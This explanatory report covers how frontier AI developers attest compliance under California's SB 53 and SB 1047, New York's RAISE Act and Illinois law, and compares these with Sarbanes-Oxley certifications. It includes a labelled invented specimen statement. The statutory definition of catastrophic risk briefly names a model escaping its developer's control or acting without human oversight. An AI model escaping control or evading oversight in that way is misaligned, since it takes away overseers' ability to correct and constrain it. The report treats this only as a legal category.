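# Compliance statements by frontier AI developers: what an officer signs, on what evidence, and who checks it

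## What a compliance statement is and who relies on it

A compliance statement is a formal declaration to a regulator that a company has met stated legal duties. Lawyers also call it an attestation or, where a statute uses that word, a certification. The fullest version proposed for developers of the most capable AI models was in California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required a senior officer to sign an account of how the company had met its safety duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that have much the same aim but use different methods.

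Officials enforcing any of these laws cannot watch a company build and test a model. The company's own staff run most of the safety tests before anyone outside has seen the model, and some models are used only by the company's researchers for internal work. An official who wants to know whether the company checked a model for help with biological weapons usually has little besides the company's account. In November 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, launched a state testing center so that the state would not have to take AI companies "at their word". But the center can study only what the companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026).

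A signature attaches a definite claim to a named person. The official can question that person later, so the signer has a reason to check the claim before signing. The signature does not let the official see any more of the model itself.

The regulator is the main reader of a compliance statement, and sometimes the only one. California requires the largest developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It exempts those summaries from public records requests, so no journalist or rival will notice if one is wrong. Customers, researchers and other governments also read published documents, and some of them know enough to catch a mistake.

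### The basic terms

The working definitions in US law come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53. AGORA's archive of AI legislation includes its text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York adopted these definitions almost word for word in the final version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*.

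A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, so a model can exceed the threshold after its first training run. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or started training one. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties discussed here apply only to large frontier developers.

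*Catastrophic risk* has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
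- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

A developer could truthfully deny any catastrophic risk and still foresee substantial harm. For example, fifty unconnected frauds of $100 million each would fall outside the definition.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a set of protocols for assessing and reducing these risks. The statute lists ten subjects for the framework to address, including cybersecurity, internal governance and the thresholds at which the developer will treat a model's capabilities as dangerous. The statute lets the developer choose those thresholds.

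A developer must publish a *transparency report* by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Some required contents are trivial, such as the release date and the languages the model supports. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. Many developers already publish a *system card*, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and both states let it serve as the transparency report.

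### Five legal devices

Five legal devices bear on what a developer claims about safety, and they are easy to run together.

| Device | Who speaks | The claim | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published report | The company | Which risks the company assessed and what it found | The company, if the report is missing or incomplete |
| Ban on false statements | Nobody is obliged to speak | None of its own; the ban covers claims the company makes elsewhere | The company, if a claim is false or misleading |
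| Officer's signed certification | A named executive, on the company's behalf | The company has met its legal duties | The company, and the executive too if the statute provides for it |
| Auditor's signed report | An outside firm | What the auditor examined and whether the company followed the rules | The auditor for the report, the company for any breach |
| Regulator's own finding | A public agency, or a court at its request | The company did or did not break the law | The company, which can contest the finding |

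SB 53 forbids a large frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements, in official filings or elsewhere, about whether it is carrying out its framework. But a developer that never claims to have complied cannot break this rule. The transparency report narrows this gap, since the developer must summarize in it the steps it took under the framework, but such a summary is not a declaration that the developer took every step the framework required.

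An officer's certification closes the gap because the officer has to make the whole claim. The officer's personal risk depends on the statute. According to a summary on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, an early draft of SB 1047 would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign an annual certification under penalty of perjury, making it a crime for the signer to lie. SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalize the developer and do not require an officer to sign a statement.

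An auditor's signature may certify only that the audit was done. Under one bill analyzed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, each AI auditor would sign and date a statement certifying that the audit "was completed". A reader would have to look in the results to learn whether the company complied. SB 1047 would have required both an audit and an officer's statement, which the legal blog Inside Global Tech listed as separate duties. Outside auditors would have produced certified reports on the developer's compliance and on its internal controls, meaning the company's own procedures for making sure that required steps happen and leave a record. The developer would also have submitted its compliance statements.

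A regulator that accepts and files a compliance statement has not endorsed it or made a finding about it, though a customer might well assume that it has. Under SB 53, only the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation, and must go to court to do so.

### From the duty to the regulator's check

The process behind a signed statement can fail at any stage: the legal duty, the tests and records, the officer's review, outside validation, the signature, or the regulator's check.

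Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before release, its safety team will test whether the finished model can help someone make biological weapons, and will add safeguards if the score passes a set threshold. The company releases a model, and its chief technology officer signs a statement that the company followed its framework.

Almost anything the team did would have satisfied a promise merely to "carry out appropriate testing", so the officer's statement would have been true but uninformative. The more specific promise makes it possible for the statement to be false. If the team ran its test in March, but engineers then trained the model for three more weeks before the April release, the statement would be false because nobody tested the finished model. If the team had tested the right version but kept no log, the statement would be true but nobody could show it. National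 Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) addresses this need for records by advising developers to keep an evidence file of evaluations, mitigation records, approvals and support for public statements.

The officer reviews a one-page memo with the line "biological testing passed". The dates are in a spreadsheet that nobody sent her. An outside evaluator might have caught the problem, but the company hired the evaluator only to judge whether the test questions were hard enough. The evaluator correctly answers that they were, and the compliance statement then cites the evaluator in support of a claim it never examined.

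A signature can provide little assurance even when the underlying work is sound. The signer may be a junior manager with no power to delay a release, or may sign only "to the best of my knowledge" after taking care to know very little. A regulator that never requests the test log will treat an inaccurate statement the same way as an accurate one.

The dates in the spreadsheet determine whether the statement is true. The review, the outside validation and the regulator's check affect only the chance that somebody finds out whether it is true, ideally before the release.

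### Compliance and adequacy

Even if the team had tested the finished model, the score had stayed below the mark and the statement were entirely true, the model could still be dangerous, because the mark might be too high or the test too easy. *Compliance* means that the developer did what its framework says, whether or not doing so makes the risk acceptable, which is a question of *adequacy*.

The California and New York laws are mostly about compliance. Both penalize a large frontier developer that fails to follow its own framework. Both also require the framework to cover how the developer reviews, before deployment, whether its safeguards are adequate, but neither sets a standard for adequacy.

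This gives companies an incentive to promise less. A cautious company that promised twenty tests and ran nineteen has broken the law, even though it ran more tests than a company that promised five and ran all five. Frameworks are public, so outsiders can compare them and embarrass the company with the weaker one, and a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This puts real pressure on a company's reputation but gives a regulator nothing to enforce. California's legislators seem to have recognized this limit, since they wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that their aim was transparency and that safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

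SB 1047 went further. According to Inside Global Tech, it would have required developers to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards against critical harms. An officer who certified compliance with that duty would have been vouching, to some degree, that the safeguards were adequate. Such a statement is more useful to the public but much harder to sign honestly, because a log can show that a test took place on a certain date but not whether the care behind it was reasonable.

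### Lies, carelessness and honest mistakes

In the case where the team tested the wrong model, the officer's statement is false, but how far she is to blame depends on what she knew and what she could have found out. If she knew that training had continued after the test, she lied. If an engineer had warned her by email and she signed without following it up, she was careless. If she checked the log herself, but a software fault had attached the wrong version number to the test, she made an honest mistake.

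SB 53 draws the line between the second case and the third. Its ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that "was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so good faith does not excuse carelessness. The RAISE Act has the same exception. An earlier article in the National Law Review described New York's ban as covering only statements that a developer "knowingly" made, but the ban in the final text of the New York State Senate's bill omits that word. The change matters because a ban on only knowing falsehoods would protect an executive who avoids asking questions.

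The good-faith exception covers only statements. Failure to follow the framework is a separate violation with no such exception, so in the case of the software fault, the company might escape a penalty for what it said and still owe one for releasing a model it had not tested as promised. The text also does not specify whose good faith counts. In a company of several thousand people, somebody may have known about the extra three weeks of training even if the author of the report did not. A signature requirement would make this easier to settle, since at least the signer's knowledge would clearly count.

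### The law in December 2026

No US state law on frontier AI now in force requires an officer to sign a statement of compliance. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require one, and neither does New York's RAISE Act. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act's final amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

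New York's nearest equivalent to a signed statement is a registration form, in which the company does not claim to have met its safety duties. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), a section of the act, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and three points of contact, and false information can bring a penalty of $1,000 for each day it goes uncorrected. According to the National Law Review, whoever registers the company on the state's website must confirm that they have authority to act for it.

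New York could add such a claim without a new statute. The RAISE Act allows a new office in the Department of Financial Services to prescribe the form of the disclosure statement and consider further reporting requirements. These powers look broad enough to include an officer's certification. The state's Attorney General, Letitia James, enforces the act's main duties. She announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

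Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

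## California's SB 1047: the signed statement in full

In late August 2024, two years before Illinois adopted its yearly audit, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco had introduced that February. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), combined an audit with a statement signed by an officer.

SB 1047 defined a *covered model* as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A *critical harm* was roughly what later laws call a catastrophic risk. The main differences were that a cyberattack had to hit critical infrastructure, the damage threshold was $500 million, and the threshold for deaths and injuries was "mass casualties", with no number given. The bill also covered other harms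 of comparable gravity.

### What the officer had to state

Section 22603(f) would have required the developer to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance every year, signed by the chief technology officer or a more senior corporate officer. Section 22603(h) set the first deadline at 30 days after the developer released the model or began using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. Internal use counted, so a company whose engineers began writing product code with an unreleased model would have had 30 days to file. The yearly duty would have lasted only while the model stayed in commercial or public use, so a model used only inside the company might have needed just one statement.

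Both deadlines would have fallen after the model's release. The Attorney General could have read the statement and sued, but the developer would not have needed anyone's approval to release the model.

The officer had to vouch for compliance with all of section 22603, which covered cybersecurity, the ability to shut the model down, the safety protocol, testing, safeguards, the audit and the reporting of safety incidents within 72 hours. The section also banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Whistleblower protections were in a different section, so the statement did not cover them.

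Besides declaring compliance, the statement would have had to assess the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or materially enable. It would also have had to give the outcome of the developer's pre-release assessment of whether the model was "reasonably capable" of such harm. A developer that found its model capable of such harm could still have released it if safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level. The officer signing for that model would have been vouching for the safeguards as well as the test results.

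The statement also had to assess the risk that the safety and security protocol would not prevent critical harm even if the company followed it. The officer therefore had to certify the company's compliance and explain, in the same document, how the protocol might prove inadequate.

Finally, the officer had to describe how she had verified compliance, including the materials she reviewed, the testing or other evaluation that supported the statement, and contact information for any third parties "relied upon to validate compliance". Corporate officers had signed for their companies' accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but this clause required an AI executive to record her own checks. An officer who had read only a summary would have had to disclose that or make a false statement. The contact information would have let investigators reach outside evaluators directly. But the clause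 did not require the officer to rely on any third party, or to explain how much a third party had examined.

### The duties behind the signature

Other duties in the bill would have given the officer something to verify.

The protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for the developer or a third party "to readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. A promise to test appropriately would have failed that standard. The developer also had to describe its testing procedure, the conditions for shutting the model down, and how it could change the protocol. It had to publish the protocol with redactions and give the Attorney General the full version on request.

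The duty to keep test records was more demanding. Before release, the developer had to record the specific tests it used and their results, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the tests. It had to keep those records for as long as the model remained available, plus five years. A score alone would not be enough, because someone repeating a test would need at least the questions, the settings, the grading method and the exact model version.

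The developer also had to designate senior personnel to make sure that employees and contractors followed the protocol, and to monitor and report on how the company carried it out. The signing officer did not have to be one of them, but her review would naturally have drawn on their reports.

From January 1, 2026, the bill would have required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor, with access to unredacted materials, would have written a detailed assessment of the company's steps to comply, any breaches found, and its internal controls, including whether the senior personnel had real power to do their job. The lead auditor would have had to sign the report, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy.

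These duties left gaps in timing and in access to records. The first statement was due 30 days after release, which could easily have been before the first audit. The state's Government Operations Agency had until January 1, 2027 to write binding rules for auditors, a year after audits were due to begin. The Attorney General could demand the full protocol and the full audit report, but the bill gave no similar right to the test records, so an official who doubted the testing would have had to get them another way, such as through a lawsuit.

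The bill exempted the protocol and the audit report from California's public records law, but not the compliance statement. A journalist could have obtained the statement through a records request unless a general exemption applied.

### An invented statement

Nobody ever filed a statement under SB 1047. The specimen below shows roughly what one might have looked like.

> **Invented specimen. The company, the model and the evaluator do not exist.**
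>
> To the Attorney General of California, June 5, 2026
>
> 1. Tarn Hollow AI has complied with section 22603 in developing and releasing its model Corvid-3.
> 2. Without safeguards, Corvid-3 could materially help a trained biologist to make a weapon capable of mass casualties; we found no comparable ability to attack critical infrastructure.
> 3. We completed our pre-release assessment on May 4, concluded that Corvid-3 is reasonably capable of materially enabling a critical harm, and added filters for biological questions before we released it on May 11.
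> 4. Even if we follow our protocol, a user might defeat the filters by a method that our testers did not try, and we consider this the likeliest way for the protocol to fail.
> 5. Before signing, I read the protocol, the full test report and the log of model versions, and I questioned the head of testing about every recorded departure from the protocol.
> 6. In support of this statement, our staff put 1,200 biological questions to the released version of Corvid-3, with the filters on and with them off.
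> 7. I relied on Pell Street Labs, whose contact details I attach, to confirm that our staff ran these tests as the protocol requires.
>
> Signed, Chief Technology Officer

| Sentence | Evidence it needs | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record for every duty in the section, from cybersecurity to incident reports | One missed duty, such as reporting a safety incident after five days instead of three |
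| 2 | Results for biology and for cyberattacks, with safeguards off | A result in the company's files showing that the model can plan an attack on a power grid |
| 3 | A dated assessment, and a release record showing that the filters were on | An assessment that the team finished on May 14, or one with a different conclusion |
| 4 | A written analysis of how the protocol could fail | A memo showing that the company thought another failure likelier |
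| 5 | File-access logs, meeting notes and the list of departures | The officer read a two-page summary instead of the report |
| 6 | Test logs that identify the model version | The staff tested a version from April |
| 7 | The evaluator's report and its contract | Pell Street never saw the test logs |

Sentence 1 makes the statement's broadest claim. A single late incident report would prove it false, but its most important parts are the hardest to disprove, because the main safety duties required only "reasonable care". Two honest engineers could disagree about whether a company had met that standard. A court would have judged it by the quality of the company's protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the company investigated the risks.

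Sentence 5 is much easier to test. An investigator who knows nothing about AI could use the file-access log to show that the officer never opened the test report.

The required description of testing can also expose a weak claim elsewhere in the document. In sentence 2, the company reports that it "found no" ability to attack infrastructure, which would be true even if nobody had looked. Sentence 6 lists only biological questions, so an attentive official would ask what cyberattack tests the company had run.

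Sentence 4 is mostly opinion, so it would be false only if the company did not believe it. If a user later defeats the filters, a plaintiff will cite the sentence as proof that the company foresaw the danger, so a cautious lawyer would want it to be as vague as possible. But the bill also made the quality of a company's risk investigation relevant to whether the company had taken reasonable care, which gave the lawyer some reason to keep the detail.

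### How the drafting changed

The officer's description of her own checking was a late addition to the bill. In the California Legislature's text of April 8, 2024, the main safety claim came before training, when a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its planned model would have a hazardous capability. If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, it had to file an annual certification with a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. A later April version, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), added the perjury wording to that annual certification.

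| Version (2024) | Recipient of the annual filing | Filing under penalty of perjury | Officer describes her checking | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Frontier Model Division | No | No | "As appropriate" |
| June 5 | Frontier Model Division | Yes | No | "As appropriate" |
| June 20 | Frontier Model Division | Yes | Yes | From 2028, an accredited auditor's certificate before release |
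| July 3 | Frontier Model Division | Yes | Yes | From 2028, yearly, with the report attached to the filing |
| Final | Attorney General | No | Yes | From 2026, yearly, with a redacted report published |

The June changes came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which marked its amendments in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on June 18. The committee removed the exemption for models that developers had declared harmless in advance. It agreed with critics that developers could not sensibly assess a model "before it exists", and it saw little sense in exempting some very large models from a bill based on the premise that such models are risky. It also made outside audits mandatory. In the annual certification, it replaced a clause that let the Division ask for any other useful information with a requirement for the officer's account of her verification.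 The committee explained the other changes in its commentary, but not this one.

The California Legislature's July 3 text reduced the auditor's role. Starting in 2028, the June version would have barred a developer from releasing a model without an accredited auditor's certificate, while the July version only required the developer to hire an auditor each year and attach the latest report to its certification.

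The largest changes came in August. Nathan Calvin described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Wiener removed the penalty of perjury, renamed the certification a "statement", and replaced the duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. He also dropped the Frontier Model Division in response to complaints about bureaucracy, and the statements would go to the Attorney General instead.

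Under an earlier draft, the Frontier Model Division would have had to review the certifications every year and publish a summary of its findings. The final text moved the Division's rule-making to the Government Operations Agency but did not assign the reviews to anyone. The Attorney General would have received the statements but would not have been required to read them.

### The argument over perjury

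Business groups opposed the perjury clause from the start. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, objected in April that developers would have to certify a model's safety under penalty of perjury, even though the certainty this required was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". Chris Lengerich, founder of Context Fund, made a similar point about timing in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, calling it impossible to account for a model's hazardous capabilities before training it.

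The startup accelerator Y Combinator organized a letter warning that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the trade group Chamber of Progress pointed out that perjury in California carries a sentence of up to four years. It compared the bill to prosecuting Ford because someone drove a Mustang to a bank robbery.

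Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (July 1, 2024) said that perjury requires an intentional lie. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he wrote, and neither are wrong predictions about how a model will perform. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) agreed with his reading of the law. A prosecutor would have had to prove that the signer knew the information was false, and prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win a conviction. Brookings also noted a concern that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause.

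Wiener was right about the jail claim, because an officer who sincerely reported that her safeguards were reasonable would not have committed perjury if they later failed. The complaint about having to swear to what an untrained model could do had been fair, but the June amendments had dealt with it before he wrote.

A narrower objection survived. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* argued that developers could not know what they were swearing to, because even leading researchers disagreed about what protections were "appropriate". It suggested that developers might protect themselves by relying on expert advice, which would help to show that they had not meant to lie. Vague duties would have made officers nervous, but they would also have made convictions harder, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that an officer knew her safeguards were not "appropriate"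 when the experts disagreed. An officer who relied on experts to validate compliance would also have had to give the state the experts' contact details.

The perjury clause would have mattered most for the plain facts in the statement, such as whether the officer had read the test report, because a false claim about them is easy to recognize as a lie. The June amendments had added such facts to the certification, but two months later Wiener removed the criminal penalty that suited them best. Brookings thought the change might make little difference because perjury convictions are so rare. That is probably right about convictions, but an executive may read a document more carefully before signing it under penalty of perjury, even if she doesn't expect to be prosecuted.

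### A false statement that hurt nobody

Suppose the officer in the specimen had read only a two-page summary, despite what she wrote in sentence 5. Suppose also that the tests had gone as planned, the filters had worked and nobody had been harmed.

Section 22606 allowed the Attorney General to seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For a covered model trained from scratch, the maximum for a first violation would have been above $10 million. But this penalty applied only to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The officer's false sentence did neither, so the company would not have owed this penalty.

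Even after a disaster, the false sentence might not have led to the penalty, because the bill required the violation to have caused the harm. If a terrorist had used Corvid-3 to make a weapon, the Attorney General could have argued that missing safeguards caused the deaths. It would have been much harder to argue that a false sentence in a document filed after release had caused them.

Section 22606 listed other remedies that did not require harm. A court could have declared that the company broke the law, issued an injunction, awarded attorney's fees or granted "any other relief" it thought appropriate. Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, which would be difficult to show here. Damages would have required somebody to have suffered a loss. The most likely result under the bill itself was a declaration and an order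 to pay the state's attorney's fees. A court might have ordered a corrected statement as "other relief", but it would probably have hesitated to impose a fine that the legislature had reserved for harmful violations.

Under the text of SB 1047, only the main penalty required harm, and the harm did not have to be "critical". Brookings was therefore wrong to write that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* was closer, since it noted that the Attorney General could also seek an injunction.

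Under the July text, by contrast, the civil penalty applied to any violation from 2026 on, harmful or not, while a court could issue an injunction only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The company could have owed millions of dollars for the officer's false sentence, and the officer could have faced prosecution. Wiener wrote in his July 1 letter that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe followed, but the text at the time had no such limit on civil penalties. Brookings considered the August change the most significant amendment to the bill and reported that Anthropic had asked for it.

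That left the state's other laws against false statements. Calvin wrote that the new statements would "conform with existing law" on submitting false documents to a public agency, and Brookings described this as California's standard civil liability for lying to the government. SB 1047 left such laws in force but did not name any of them or set a penalty amount. Its own ban covered only false statements about the safety and security protocol that already violated another state law. The bill required the developer to file the statement, so it did not penalize the officer personally.

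If a company and its auditor had told the same lie and nobody was harmed, SB 1047 would have let the state fine only the auditor. The bill prohibited auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations. An auditor who broke the audit rules intentionally or recklessly could have faced a civil penalty even if nobody was harmed, up to a total of $10 million for related violations. The penalty clause cited the wrong paragraph for the ban on misrepresentation, but its wording was broad enough to cover such misrepresentations.

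### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reported that his concerns were about which models the bill covered, not about the officer's signature.

The concern about coverage was reasonable. The bill selected models by computing power and cost, which are only rough guides to danger, so it would have required a statement every year for an expensive but harmless model and none for a cheap model that could help to make a weapon. In June, the Assembly committee had thought that a model trained with a tenth of the threshold computing power might one day be capable of critical harm, and that models at the threshold might turn out to be harmless. Its remedy was to let the state update the computing threshold from 2027. The $100 million minimum for newly trained models would have stayed, apart from inflation adjustments, until the legislature changed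 it.

According to Senator Wiener's office, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener later wrote SB 53, which left out the signed statement.

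## Signed certifications in accounting and cybersecurity, and whether they worked

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so the signed statement it would have required was never tried. Evidence on what such a signature achieves has to come from fields where executives already sign. Chief executives in the United States have certified their companies' accounts since 2002, and financial companies in New York have certified their cybersecurity since 2018. From 2024 until January 2026, the federal government required many of its software suppliers to attest that they developed their products securely.

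### What executives sign under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The heads of both companies claimed that they had not known what their finance staff were doing. Section 302 of the Act makes that excuse harder to use. With every quarterly and annual report, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must each certify that:

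- they have reviewed the report;
- based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing that would make it misleading;
- based on their knowledge, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition in all material respects;
- they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that important information reaches the signers, and have evaluated how well they work;
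- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls, and about any fraud by people with a significant role in them.

The knowledge qualifier applies only to the two claims about the report's contents. An executive who knew nothing about a fraud may still have signed a false certification if she never evaluated the controls that should have revealed it. SB 1047 would have put similar pressure on an AI executive by requiring her to describe her own checks.

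Section 906 requires a second, shorter certificate, backed by criminal penalties, in which the same two executives state that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. One who does so "willfully" faces up to 20 years and $5 million. The Act does not explain how "willful" certification differs from "knowing" certification.

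Under section 404, management must also report each year on whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, the outside auditor examines those controls and gives its own opinion. If a company requires two managers to approve every large payment, the auditor might check forty of those payments for both approvals. The executive and the auditor then answer the same narrow question from the same records, and a false answer from one can contradict the other's. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from the requirement for an auditor's opinion, mainly because of its cost.

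A chief executive cannot inspect the ledgers of two hundred subsidiaries, so many large companies ask managers further down to sign certifications too, although the Act does not require this. For example, the controller of a German subsidiary certifies its sales figures to the head of the European division, who certifies the division's figures to the chief financial officer. A controller who doubts the figures must either say so or sign anyway. But each person in this chain may sign only because the person below has signed, and the chief executive then learns little about whether the figures are right. In an AI company, the chain would have to reach the engineer who knows which version of the model the team tested.

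### Whether investors learned anything

The first mass certification came from an order issued before the Act. On June 27, 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, told the chief executives and finance chiefs of large companies to swear that, to their knowledge, their latest reports were accurate. The order gave 688 firms a deadline of August 14. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) used it as a natural experiment in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* If investors learned something new from the signatures, shares of firms that certified should have risen around the date of certification, and shares of firms that missed the deadline should have fallen the next day.

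Studies of this kind look for an *abnormal return*, the part of a share's movement that the wider market does not explain. It is often calculated as R − (α + βR_m), where R is the share's return that day, R_m is the market's return, β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is the share's usual drift. Bhattacharya and his coauthors found no reaction in either group. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem said in a 2007 Florida State University press release. Griffin and Lont, in *Taking the Oath*, also found no significant reaction.

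Other studies of the same order did find a stock market reaction. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang et al., 2006) found positive abnormal returns, on average, for firms whose executives certified. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found the same for the parent companies of banks. An earlier version of Hirtle's paper, covering 42 of these companies, reported an average gain of 0.3 to 0.6 percent on the day of certification, or $30 million to $60 million for a company worth $10 billion.

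Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of companies. Outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of a bank's loans, and Hirtle found that the size of the stock market reaction was linked to signs of this difficulty, such as credit agencies disagreeing about the bank's rating. Investors could learn something from a signed certification at such a bank, but nothing from one at a supermarket chain that dozens of analysts already understand. The signer may matter too, since Zhang and Wiersema (2009), in *Stock market reaction to CEO certification*, found that the reaction varied with the chief executive's background.

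Noise is another likely reason. Hundreds of firms certified within a few days, in a turbulent month, and the S&P 500 rose about 4 percent on August 14 alone. On such a day, an error of 0.1 in estimating β produces a false abnormal return of 0.4 percentage points, as large as the effect Hirtle measured. Her result is less exposed to this problem than it might seem, because it came mostly from companies that certified before the deadline.

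Even a clean result would be limited evidence, because share prices respond only to surprises. If the order had frightened every finance department into rechecking its books and made every certified report accurate, but investors had expected this, prices would not have moved on the day of the signature. The flat prices therefore do not show whether the signature made the accounts more accurate. They also reflect a single order, whereas section 302 makes executives sign four times a year.

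### Whether the accounts improved

To study the accounts themselves, researchers mostly looked at *accruals*, the gap between a company's reported earnings and the cash it took in. Part of this gap is routine, such as a December sale that the customer pays for in March, and part depends on judgment, such as an estimate of how many customers will never pay. Researchers use a statistical model to predict the routine part from figures like sales growth, and treat the remainder, the *discretionary accruals*, as a rough sign of how much managers skewed reported earnings.

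Lobo and Zhou (2006), in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, compared company reports from before and after the Act and its certification requirement. Discretionary accruals fell, and companies recorded losses sooner than gains. Executives who might go to prison for overstating profits had apparently become more cautious. Wilson, of the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, applied a similar measure to more than 4,000 firms from 2000 to 2005 and found no improvement in earnings quality.

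These results are easier to reconcile than they look, because cautious accounts can still be inaccurate. A manager can understate profits in a good year and release the hidden amount in a bad one. Zhou (2008), in *Financial reporting after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, pointed out that conservative reporting could therefore be consistent with *more* manipulation. Cohen, Dey and Lys, who had found less manipulation of earnings after the Act, reported in 2008 that managers had partly switched to other methods, such as cutting research spending to meet a profit target. These methods leave the books technically correct, so an officer can honestly certify them.

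None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of the signature. The same Act gave auditors a new regulator, restricted the consulting work they could sell to audit clients and strengthened audit committees, all just after the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Signing may have made executives more careful, but stricter auditors would explain Lobo and Zhou's finding equally well.

*Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose executives certified voluntarily were less likely than others to inflate their earnings. This does not show that section 302 makes the remaining companies more credible, as the paper suggests it may. A voluntary signature is informative because a dishonest executive can decline to give it. Once the law requires everybody to sign, a signature no longer distinguishes honest executives from dishonest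 ones, unless something else deters false signatures.

### The Scrushy trial

The threat of prison was supposed to deter false certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Alabama, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. In 2003 prosecutors charged its founder, Richard Scrushy, who became the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the Act. Fifteen former HealthSouth executives pleaded guilty, including all five who had served as chief financial officer. Several testified that Scrushy had directed the fraud, and one of them had secretly recorded him for the FBI. Scrushy's lawyers argued that the chief financial officers had run it without his knowledge. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

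Nobody disputed that Scrushy had signed or that the numbers were false. The dispute was over what he knew, and the main witnesses on that point had admitted to fraud and hoped for shorter sentences. In 2009 an Alabama judge, hearing a shareholders' lawsuit without a jury, found Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. The judge had only to find it more likely than not that Scrushy had known, while the jury in the criminal trial had needed proof beyond reasonable doubt.

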